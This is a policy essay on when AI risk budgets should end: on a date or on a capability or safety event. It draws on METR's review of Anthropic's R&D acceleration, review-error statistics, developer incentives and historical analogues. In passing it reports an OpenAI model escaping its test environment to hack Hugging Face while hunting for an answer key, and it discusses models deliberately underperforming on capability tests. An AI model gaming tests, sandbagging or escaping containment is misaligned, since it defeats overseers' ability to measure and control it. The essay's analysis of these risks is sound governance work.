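In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private version and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold by 15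 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models at that date was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees to produce their own estimate that progress had roughly doubled. Their main analysis found that scores on a combined index of many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 that reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about test difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. With a threshold of two, the same data could therefore put Anthropic well below or well above it.

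On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner observes, the last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But the company did not say in the announcement which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

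An assessor could therefore have defended a date as early as 15 July or as late as 10 November. For illustration, if three companies each ran a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month, the combined risk over the four months between those dates would be 11 percent, which is more than an entire 10 percent budget.

Outsiders can't settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Even people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. A rival government that had agreed to end a joint budget based on such a finding would have to take the finding on trust.

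Letting Anthropic act on expectations makes sense for a threshold that adds precautions, because test results arrive only after the research that produced them. The same rule would be bad for declaring a safety result, because it would lift the limits before anyone had seen the method work. A capability level that ends one budget and starts a stricter one is more like Anthropic's threshold, so declaring it reached too early is safer than declaring it too late.

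### When the score and the danger come apart

Anthropic's index also covers mostly tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how far it reflects the ability to do open-ended research or take over a data center. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. A legislature that had written only the fourth into law would not have seen that evidence.

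Tests also stop distinguishing better models from worse ones once models get nearly everything right. This has happened to Anthropic's best tests of research tasks and to METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. And a model can get a good score by cheating. In an incident that Kokotajlo discussed with 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI model looking for an answer key broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, which is better evidence about the risk of hacking than the model's score.

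An assessor who sees only released products will also have out-of-date evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. AI Futures Project wants auditors to test companies' internal models, partly with private tests that are harder to game.

The Bank of England had a similar problem even though its measure was much better. On 7 August 2013 it said it would not consider raising its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment, then 7.8 percent, had fallen to 7 percent. It expected this to take nearly three years, until 2016. In January 2014 official figures put unemployment at 7.1 percent, and by April it was 6.9 percent, more than two years earlier than the Bank had forecast.

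Unemployment had fallen faster than the economy had recovered. Output per worker was weak, so firms had hired more people than the Bank of England expected for the amount they produced. In February 2014 the Bank estimated that the economy still had spare capacity of 1 to 1.5 percent of national output, and it replaced the unemployment threshold with broader guidance. It did not raise interest rates above 0.5 percent until August 2018.

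The Bank could keep the rate low because it had promised only to reconsider at 7 percent, and because it had plenty of other data showing that the economy was weak. If lawmakers end a risk budget automatically at a test score, they give up the chance to reconsider, and they may have no other data on AI to check the score against.

### How often a careful review would be wrong

Suppose that 20 percent of the safety methods that developers submit for review really are safe, and that a review passes 80 percent of the safe ones and 5 percent of the unsafe ones. (These figures and the ones that follow are illustrations.) Out of 100 methods, the review passes 16 of the 20 safe ones and 4 of the 80 unsafe ones. One pass in five is therefore wrong, even though the review catches 95 percent of the unsafe methods. In general, the share of passes that are wrong is

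w = f(1 − s) / (f(1 − s) + ds)

where s is the share of submitted methods that are safe, d is the chance that a safe method passes, and f is the chance that an unsafe one does. If only 5 percent of methods are safe, more than half of all passes are wrong. If half are safe, about 6 percent are. A pass means least when few methods work, so the first announced success deserves the most suspicion.

Developers whose methods fail a review will try again. If an unsafe method has a 5 percent chance of passing each review, and the reviews are independent, it has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one of 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). If every rejected method could be reviewed up to 20 times, about 72 percent of the methods that eventually passed would be unsafe.

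An assessor could require two passes in a row. If the reviews were independent, this would reduce the share of passes that are wrong from 20 percent to 1.5 percent, but real reviews often share tests and assumptions. If half the unsafe methods that pass the first review also pass the second, about 14 percent of double passes are still wrong. A second review by a different team using different tests therefore helps far more than running the same tests again.

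### Sharing one error allowance among many reviews

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a clinical trial before it is finished. If they analyze the data once, at the usual standard, a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop at the first positive result, the chance is about 14 percent.

In *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (1983), the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed treating the 5 percent as an allowance that researchers spend over the whole trial. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose a curve that sets how much of the allowance they may have spent by the time they have collected a given share of the data. Each check can use only what the curve has released since the last one. One of the curves is

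A(t) = 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96 / √t))

where t is the share of the planned data collected so far and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It releases almost nothing early on, so only an overwhelming result can stop the trial at the first check. Another of their curves spends the allowance more evenly.

| Share of data collected | Allowance spent, cautious curve | Allowance spent, more even curve |
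|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.01 percent | 1.8 percent |
| One half | 0.6 percent | 3.1 percent |
| Three quarters | 2.4 percent | 4.1 percent |
| All | 5 percent | 5 percent |

Researchers don't have to decide in advance how many checks to make, which would suit an AI assessor who can't know how often developers will apply. The cautious curve also suits a field where early claims are the most likely to be false.

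However, a trial has a planned amount of data, whereas a budget that ends on an event may have no last review. The assessor could instead divide up a 5 percent allowance for passing an unsafe method, giving half to the first review, a quarter to the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. But by the tenth review the permitted chance would be about one in 20,000, and no existing safety test could be shown to be that reliable.

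All developers would also have to share the allowance. If ten companies each had their own 5 percent allowance and each submitted an unsafe method, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one passed, which would be enough to close the budget.

### Charging a wrong declaration to the budget

An error allowance limits how often the assessor closes the budget wrongly, but it doesn't include the danger that follows. A risk budget should, because otherwise the count stops at the declaration and the risk that the declaration is wrong never appears in it. If P₀ is the chance of catastrophe before the budget closes, w is the chance that the declaration is wrong and c is the chance of catastrophe after a wrong one, the total to hold against the budget is

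P = P₀ + (1 − P₀) × w × c

Suppose that one in five declarations that the milestone has been reached is wrong, and that developers who proceed with an unsafe method have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Relying on a declaration then adds a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, which would use up a whole 10 percent budget even if developers had taken no risk beforehand.

If developers had already used 8 percent, no more than about 4.3 percent of declarations could be wrong. With the same mix of safe and unsafe methods, the review would have to pass fewer than 0.9 percent of the unsafe ones instead of 5 percent.

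Reviewers could try to measure how often they miss flaws by building models with deliberate flaws and counting how many they catch. Anthropic already uses experience with deliberately adversarial training as part of its case that hidden misalignment is unlikely. But reviewers would have to catch 59 flawed models in a row to be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 5 percent, and about 330 in a row to be equally confident that they miss fewer than 0.9 percent. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

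A stricter review also takes longer, and the systems already in use pose a risk in the meantime. If a stricter review cut wrong declarations from 20 percent to 4 percent, the risk of closing the budget would fall from 10 percent to 2 percent. That reduction would justify waiting up to about eight more years at a hazard rate of 1.05 percent a year, or about four at twice that rate.

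## Who gains from declaring the event early or late

Even a disinterested assessor can misjudge a closing event, and most people close to the decision have a stake in it. Developers supply much of the evidence, governments appoint the assessor, and either could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the month the budget closes.

### What an early declaration is worth to a developer

A developer gains from an early declaration when

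G > L + F

where G is the extra profit from escaping the limits sooner, L is the developer's own expected loss from catastrophe, and F is the penalty it expects to pay for a false claim. Suppose a company could get the budget closed 12 months early and would earn an extra $2 billion a month. G is then $24 billion. If L is $10 billion and F is $5 billion, the company comes out $9 billion ahead. (These figures, and the later ones that build on them, are illustrations.)

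The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so an extra 2 percent chance of ruin costs a company worth $500 billion an expected $10 billion. If the ruin came from human extinction, the same 2 percent chance would mean about 160 million expected deaths.

A catastrophe would kill the company's executives too, so many of them would presumably refuse the trade. But this depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is, and people can sincerely overrate their own safety work. If ten companies estimate the danger honestly and any of them can ask for the budget to close, the first to ask will probably be the one with the lowest estimate.

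A regulator could try to remove the temptation to make a false declaration by setting a larger penalty. In the example, the expected penalty would have to reach $14 billion. If regulators caught and punished only one false declaration in four, the fine would have to be $56 billion. Nobody could collect it after an extinction, so it deters a company only if investigators are likely to expose the false claim before the harm happens. And if closing the budget frees every developer, they all profit, but only the company that made the claim risks the fine.

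### Who would rather wait

Some groups gain if the declaration comes late. A company or country that is behind gets time to catch up while the limits hold back the leader. A company that already sells the best permitted model may not mind limits that stop newcomers from building a better one. People who oppose AI because of its effect on jobs or electricity bills may want the limits to continue however safe the technology becomes.

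The assessor's staff may also lose their jobs or influence when the budget closes. Even if they don't care about that, they have reason to be cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster after an early closure but would hardly notice the medicines a late one had delayed.

Who gains also depends on what happens after the closing event. If a budget closes when AI reaches a stated capability and a stricter budget then opens, developers gain from a late declaration. The same company might therefore exaggerate a safety result one year and understate a capability the next.

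### Ways to influence the declaration

Someone who wants to change the timing can redefine the event. For example, a law might keep the budget open until a safety method works on "all models in use", and officials might later issue guidance that excludes models a company uses only internally. The budget could then close much sooner without any change to the law's text.

Choosing the test can have the same effect. Some reasonable methods put Anthropic's recent acceleration above its threshold of two and others put it below, so a company free to choose the method could often choose the result without falsifying anything.

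A company can also try to choose the assessor or pressure one. AI Futures Project expects AI companies to press risk assessors to accept that the companies' systems aren't dangerous, and considers it hard to build an institution that can resist. It also warns that a government could use a system based on assessors' judgment to punish a company it dislikes. Corruption is easier to catch when the rule limits something countable, such as the share of computing power a company uses for research, than when it depends on a risk estimate, because nobody can prove that the assessor's judgment was biased. Legislators therefore have some reason to prefer a countable event even if it tracks the danger less closely.

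The last method is to withhold evidence. A developer can leave out a failed experiment, submit it after the decision or call it a trade secret. It can also hide what a model can do. AI Futures Project suggests that companies facing tighter limits on more capable AI might make their models underperform on tests of AI research ability. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, and by having AI systems check the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

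A model might also underperform without anyone at the company intending it, if it recognized the test and had goals that a high score would threaten. The developer would then report a false score in good faith, and a penalty for lying would not prevent this.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract whose terms depended on AI reaching a stated capability, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The contract was commercial and didn't limit anyone's risk, but it shows how companies behave when a lot of money depends on declaring that AI has reached a milestone.

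Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 agreement became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licenses did not cover such a system. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI as saying, "The board determines when we've attained AGI."

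OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its most valuable technology by declaring that it had built AGI. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and, according to Fortune (2025), reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon.

By then the two companies had reportedly changed the definition. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed agreement from the previous year. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

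The two definitions could give very different dates. AI that outperformed people at most work might earn little if rivals sold something similar cheaply, while a much less capable system might earn $100 billion from advertising. The profit test is therefore a poor measure of the technology's capability, but it protects investors, since Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

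In October 2025, the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI by requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). TechRadar described the old clause as "a rather vague trigger pullable by OpenAI alone". The announcement did not explain who would choose the panel or what evidence it would use. The panel also protected only against an early declaration, because it would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI and would have no role if OpenAI delayed a declaration.

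The new terms also left both companies with less at stake in when AGI was declared, though OpenAI could still gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, but would spread the payments over a longer period.

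In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but did not state the definition. The revenue share was still running then, so the panel had evidently not verified AGI. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that no longer depended on AGI, and Microsoft published the same terms. Microsoft's license to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", a phrase Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause.

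OpenAI gave "greater predictability" as a benefit of the change. The companies chose dates even though they had good lawyers and knew more about OpenAI's technology than any outside assessor would. Their choice should worry anyone who wants a budget to end on a capability level.

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI is weaker evidence about safety limits, because a badly chosen date in it only moves money from one company to the other. Microsoft, whose stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, also had the means and the motive to challenge a premature declaration. The public would suffer most from a budget that closed too early, but is not in a comparable position to object.

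### Withdrawing a polio vaccine too early

Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. Where too few children are immune, the vaccine virus can spread from person to person and mutate until it causes paralysis again. Poliovirus has three types, and wild type 2 was last detected in 1999. So health officials wanted to remove type 2 from the vaccine. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories did so within two weeks.

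According to the World Health Organization's *Report of the SAGE Polio Working Group Meeting* (2015), planners had required at least six months without any persistent type 2 vaccine virus before choosing the date. A strain counted as persistent if it kept spreading for more than six months after its detection. Countries also had to meet five readiness criteria. But in April 2015 WHO's vaccine advisers judged that progress was on track and told countries to plan firmly for April 2016. They would consider a delay only if the working group reported in October 2015 that the risk of continued spread was high.

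This reversed the burden of proof. Officials originally had to show that the virus was gone before they set a date, but now they would consider changing the date only if someone showed that the danger was high. In September 2015, the working group unanimously recommended going ahead. It concluded that persistent strains had "probably" stopped spreading, although the last detection in Nigeria had been only four months earlier.

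The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the program, commissioned an evaluation in 2023. A draft annex, GPEI's *Trigger, Prerequisites, Readiness, & Other Important Considerations* (2024), marks the condition on persistent virus as not met, because of virus reported in the Nigerian state of Borno on 28 April 2016. The program had 519 million of the 750 million doses it planned to stockpile against outbreaks. Forty-nine countries lacked the injected vaccine meant to protect children after the withdrawal, and seven type 2 strains were spreading undetected.

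In *Study shows “the switch” was a success*, Sutter, then working at WHO, initially called the withdrawal a major achievement. Molodecky and Sutter (2024) later concluded in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* that "the switch was a failure". Since the withdrawal, type 2 vaccine virus had paralyzed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, compared with 318 recorded cases in the six years or so before it, and GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks.

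Closing too early was part of the problem, but Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame the program for failing to stop outbreaks afterward and its leaders for not recognizing how serious the outbreaks were. Molodecky and Sutter think people would judge the withdrawal very differently if Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had stopped their first outbreaks as quickly as Pakistan and Syria did.

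The advisers had reasons to go ahead even without a selfish motive. The type 2 part of the vaccine was paralyzing an estimated 100 to 200 children a year, and the advisers noted that some risk of outbreaks would remain whatever date they chose. A coordinated withdrawal also had to be planned long in advance, because factories had to change production and regulators had to approve the replacement vaccine. Governments ending an AI risk budget together might likewise have to set a date before the event has happened, and would then find it awkward to postpone.

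### The whaling moratorium that outlasted its review

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision required the commission to assess the effects on whale stocks no later than 1990 and to consider other limits. In risk-budget terms, this was a pause with a backstop review.

The commission's scientists developed the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating how many whales people could safely catch, and the commission accepted it. But the IWC (1994) reaffirmed that the method should not be used until a wider management scheme was written into the commission's binding rules. The IWC (1999) was still working on that scheme, which included inspectors and observers, and would not consider catch limits above zero until it was finished. Two decades after the planned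 review, governments discussed a compromise prepared by the IWC (2010), but catch limits and international trade were still the hardest points to settle, and the moratorium stayed in place.

Requiring inspection was reasonable, since a safe catch limit protects whales only if whalers obey it. But each new requirement also postponed the commission's vote on whaling itself. IWC's *The 'moratorium'* explains that the 1982 decision reflected both scientific uncertainty and disagreement over whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better science could settle only the uncertainty. Because changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes, members who objected to whaling in principle could keep the moratorium with little more than a quarter.

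An AI budget that ended on a safety result could go the same way if many of its supporters wanted limits for other reasons. Legislators could avoid this by writing those reasons into the closing event, as the Future of Life Institute does when it asks for public support as well as scientific consensus. Companies would then at least know that a safety result alone would not end the limits.

### Criteria, assessors and published evidence

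Legislators can fix the criteria before anyone knows whom they will favor. The polio program did so, but had no firm rule for what would happen if a criterion was not met. Some criteria were also too loose to check, so Molodecky and Sutter proposed standards for them years later. A stronger law would keep the limits in force until every criterion was met, and require a new vote of the legislature to add, drop or reword one. That would make it harder for companies to weaken the criteria and for opponents to keep adding to them, but it would also make a badly chosen criterion harder to replace.

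Independent assessors help if the people who gain from the answer don't appoint or pay them. AI Futures Project would use several and weight their estimates the same way for every company, which makes it harder for a government to favor one company. However, a single assessor can change an average substantially. Suppose a budget can close once the estimated hazard rate is below 1 percent a year. Four assessors estimate 1.2 percent, and a fifth gives in to pressure and reports 0.1 percent. The average is 0.98 percent, so the budget closes.

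The median would still be 1.2 percent, and a company would have to sway three of the five assessors to get the result it wanted. But a median rule can also miss a real danger that only one assessor has found. If four estimate 0.8 percent and the fifth has good reason to say 20 percent, the budget would close under the median but not under the average. A cautious rule could require both the median and the average to be below the limit.

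Independent people can also share a blind spot. According to the draft annex to the polio evaluation, the program's technical advisers missed major weaknesses in its plan. Molodecky and Sutter recommend appointing a separate group of critics before the next withdrawal. For AI, some critics could come from rival companies, which have the expertise to find flaws and a reason to look for them.

Critics need to see the evidence, though, and publishing it may help other developers build more dangerous systems. Developers could give auditors access to everything and publish less. For safety research that companies have to fund, AI Futures Project suggests publishing code and results by default, with auditors approving exceptions. If such research produced a safety result that would close the budget, outsiders could try to reproduce it before the limits ended.

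### Waiting periods and reopening

A waiting period between the declaration and the end of the limits gives critics time to find mistakes. It doesn't by itself remove the incentive to declare early, because a company that expects to wait six months can make its claim six months sooner.

What matters is the chance that someone exposes a false claim during the wait. In the earlier example, exposure would cost the company its $24 billion gain but also spare it the $10 billion expected loss. If q is the chance of exposure and the expected penalty stays at $5 billion, the early declaration is worth

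(1 − q) × (24 − 10) − 5

in billions of dollars. It stops being profitable when q reaches about 64 percent. A true declaration would also have to wait, and a six-month delay would cost the company $12 billion.

The assessor could also have the power to reopen the budget and restore the limits after discovering a mistake. If the company's gain and its own expected loss both build up evenly over the 12 months, an early declaration benefits the company only if the limits stay off for more than about four months. If the assessor usually caught mistakes within three months, the company could expect to lose by declaring early.

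But restoring a rule may not restore the earlier level of safety. Children born after the polio withdrawal grew up without type 2 immunity, and the live vaccine that health workers used against outbreaks could also start new ones. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, vaccine use within the country had started 22 of the 26 separate strains that officials detected. A regulator could not recall an AI model that people had already downloaded, or undo the danger of having trained it.

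Someone also has to decide when to reopen. The polio program had not defined failure, which, according to the draft annex, left its new directors with no guidance on when to change course. Molodecky and Sutter want the next plan to define failure in advance, with a check every three months and a final verdict at the end of the second year.

Two years may be too soon for a final verdict. In the first two years after the 2016 withdrawal, only four countries had infections, and the outlook seemed promising. Annual cases then rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth. If an unsafe AI method could take as long to show its faults, the power to reopen the budget should last well beyond the first good results.

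### Lobbying over a date

Companies can also lobby over dates. A date 12 months earlier is worth the same $24 billion to the company in the example. European governments have already moved the starting dates for rules on high-risk AI. A company's opponents can just as easily lobby for a later date.

If the budget ends on a fixed date, most of the lobbying happens when legislators set or change that date, and everyone can see the result. But a company asking for an earlier date doesn't have to show that its systems are safe, whereas a company that wants a safety result declared has to produce something an assessor can examine.

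## Whether the limits last until the date or the event

The choice between a date and an event matters only if the limits last until one of them arrives. They could fail sooner because a country cheats, a new government abandons them, or people decide they have waited long enough. Alexander's case for finishing within a decade or two relies heavily on the fear that an agreement will collapse. An economic model from November 2026 estimates how quickly one kind of pressure on an agreement grows.

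### Why cheating gets easier during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause. The leader has just reached the Automated Coder and the follower is six months behind. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume, and the other would then have a limited time to find out and restart its own program. Gan calls this time the response window.

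The follower makes progress by doing its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered. At the start, copying accounts for 81 percent of its progress. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so closing the six-month gap takes twelve months. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, the gap in capability is G, and copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, the catch-up time is

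T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

But a would not stay constant, because companies would keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later would therefore have more computing power to close the same gap.

| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
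| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Inspectors who need ten months to discover a secret project would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later. Nobody would foresee this by comparing the two countries' declared AI systems, since those systems would not have changed.

### What it costs to deter cheating

Gan values the outcome for each country at 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country whose cheating goes unnoticed gets 3.2, while its rival gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating within the response window, the rival restarts and both countries get 1.0, as they would if both raced. A country with a 32 percent chance of being caught can therefore expect about 2.5 from cheating, no more than it gets by complying.

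Let m be the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret project, and w the response window in months. The chance of discovering it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent only if

m ≥ 0.383 / w

So a shorter window requires more inspection. But inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.0556. That much inspection deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.89 months long, and the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough inspection to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than it gains from the agreement.

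Two changes would let cooperation last considerably longer. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable, and can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last until month 31.8. The model does not extend past that month, because a cheater could then no longer catch up before the scheduled restart at the end of Gan's proposed 36-month pause.

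| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Central case | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power and copies nothing | Never starts |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
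| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

AI Futures Project's Plan A has a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Gan tests a 72-month pause with the slower development in the last row, and cooperation still ends in month 19.1, or in month 27.8 with matched safety research. An illustrative extension of the central case to five years, based on Gan's equations, gives a similar result. After four years the follower could catch up in about two months, and cooperation would hold until the restart only if monitoring cost roughly a sixth of the central figure. The comparison is loose, because Plan A pauses at AI that outperforms top experts, while Gan's example pauses at the Automated Coder.

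The model's assumptions favor the agreement in one respect. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated would have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it, and the agreement holds only because the expected gain from cheating isn't worth it. A government that wanted to hold that chance to 10 percent would need about three and a half times as much inspection as the two countries are willing to pay for, even on the first day.

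In another respect the model may be too harsh, because it treats being overtaken, even briefly, as a decisive loss. Yet in Gan's simulation, the leader is still first to reach AI that outperforms top experts, in month 39.6, even if it waits the full 36 months while the follower cheats from the first day. The model also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier. Gan chose the values and monitoring costs as illustrations, so the months are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

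Whether and when cooperation is possible also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. The central case assumes that a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If governments believed the 80 percent that Gan's simulation gives, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. Cooperation would become possible only at month 6.1, after safety research had made a race more survivable, and would remain possible until month 10.4. If governments instead put the risk at 28 percent, cooperation would be worth so little to them that it would end almost immediately.

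A fairly short agreement could remove much of the danger. In the simulation, a 12-month joint pause with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. Staying within a 10 percent budget would therefore require a pause of between one and two years, which is about as long as the agreement can last. But if development at full speed takes 36 months, even a three-year pause leaves a 10.3 percent risk, and cooperation still ends in month 19. All these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches AI that outperforms top experts. If the trailing country's development stays dangerous after that, a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent risk.

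A country acting alone has less time and can pause for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. A monthly risk cap on its own companies can even raise the overall chance of catastrophe, from 80 to 97 percent in Gan's simulation. The cap causes most of its delay late, as in Gan's single-lab model, which lets an uncapped follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. A national risk budget that stayed in force until a distant event could have the same effect if no other country adopted one.

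### When governments change their minds

A regulator would have no reason to abandon Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, but only if the regulator's aims stay the same. An election or a war can change those aims.

START I, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in December 1994 and ran for its full fifteen years. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The first Trump administration left office without agreeing to extend it. The Biden administration extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have expired, so a change of government can preserve limits as well as end them.

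The extended treaty was already losing its force. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. An assessor for a risk budget in that position would still have had a limit, but no good way to check whether it was being met.

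New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months had passed by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). A risk budget that ends on a fixed date could lapse in the same way, with one side willing to extend it and the other holding out for something better.

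The nuclear deal with Iran took effect in January 2016, and its main limits on enriching uranium were to last ten to fifteen years. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The limits' end dates had helped make the deal acceptable to Iran, but Trump gave them as one of his reasons for leaving. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019.

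### Two pauses in research on dangerous viruses

The United States has twice stopped funding experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and both times it tied the restart to an event. In October 2014 the government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS until it had adopted a new policy for reviewing it. Officials adopted the policy in December 2017, and funding resumed. By then the National Institutes of Health had exempted ten of the 21 projects it first halted. The pause ended as promised, but the event that ended it was administrative. The new policy gave officials a way to review the experiments but did not by itself make any of them safer.

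The second pause began on 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It called for suspending funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until officials had completed a new policy, and it gave them 120 days to do so. The order came one day before an earlier review policy was due to take effect. Research institutions had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

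The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025. The new policy came out in late July 2026, almost eleven months late, and was due to take effect in mid-November (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes its terms). It did not restart the research, and it prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that forty projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis. The order's wording, "at least until", allowed the suspension to continue after the policy came out, and "not lifted before" in the Future of Life Institute's statement would likewise allow its limits to outlast the event they are tied to.

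| Limit | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START I | December 2009 | Ran its full term |
| New START | February 2021, extended to February 2026 | Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on its date |
| Iran deal | Main limits to last 10 to 15 years | United States left in 2018 |
| 2014 funding pause | New review policy | Ended with the policy in December 2017 |
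| 2025 funding suspension | New policy, due September 2025 | Policy came in July 2026, and the projects stayed suspended |

Five cases can't show whether dates or events last longer. The three treaties and deals were set to end on dates and the two funding pauses on events, so any difference could arise because governments were dealing with rivals in the first group and with their own grant recipients in the second. The cases also can't show how often limits fail, since one early collapse among three agreements is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 90 percent (an illustration, using a standard 95 percent confidence interval). Computing power also gets cheaper every year in a way that missiles and centrifuges don't. The cases are more useful for showing drafters of an AI agreement what to expect, such as inspections that stop before the limits do.

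### A pause that never ends

The 2025 suspension is a small example of the opposite danger, that a pause tied to an event continues indefinitely. The event that would end an AI pause might never happen, since a government that demands proof of safety may have to wait decades for a test that a deceptive system can't fool.

Restarting also becomes more frightening the longer the pause lasts, because of the build-up of computing power that Davidson warns about in Plan A. At the growth rate in Gan's model, computing power would increase about a thousandfold in five years. A government that feared a sudden jump in capability might extend the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger. After several generations, people might regard a world without advanced AI as normal and stop thinking of the pause as temporary.

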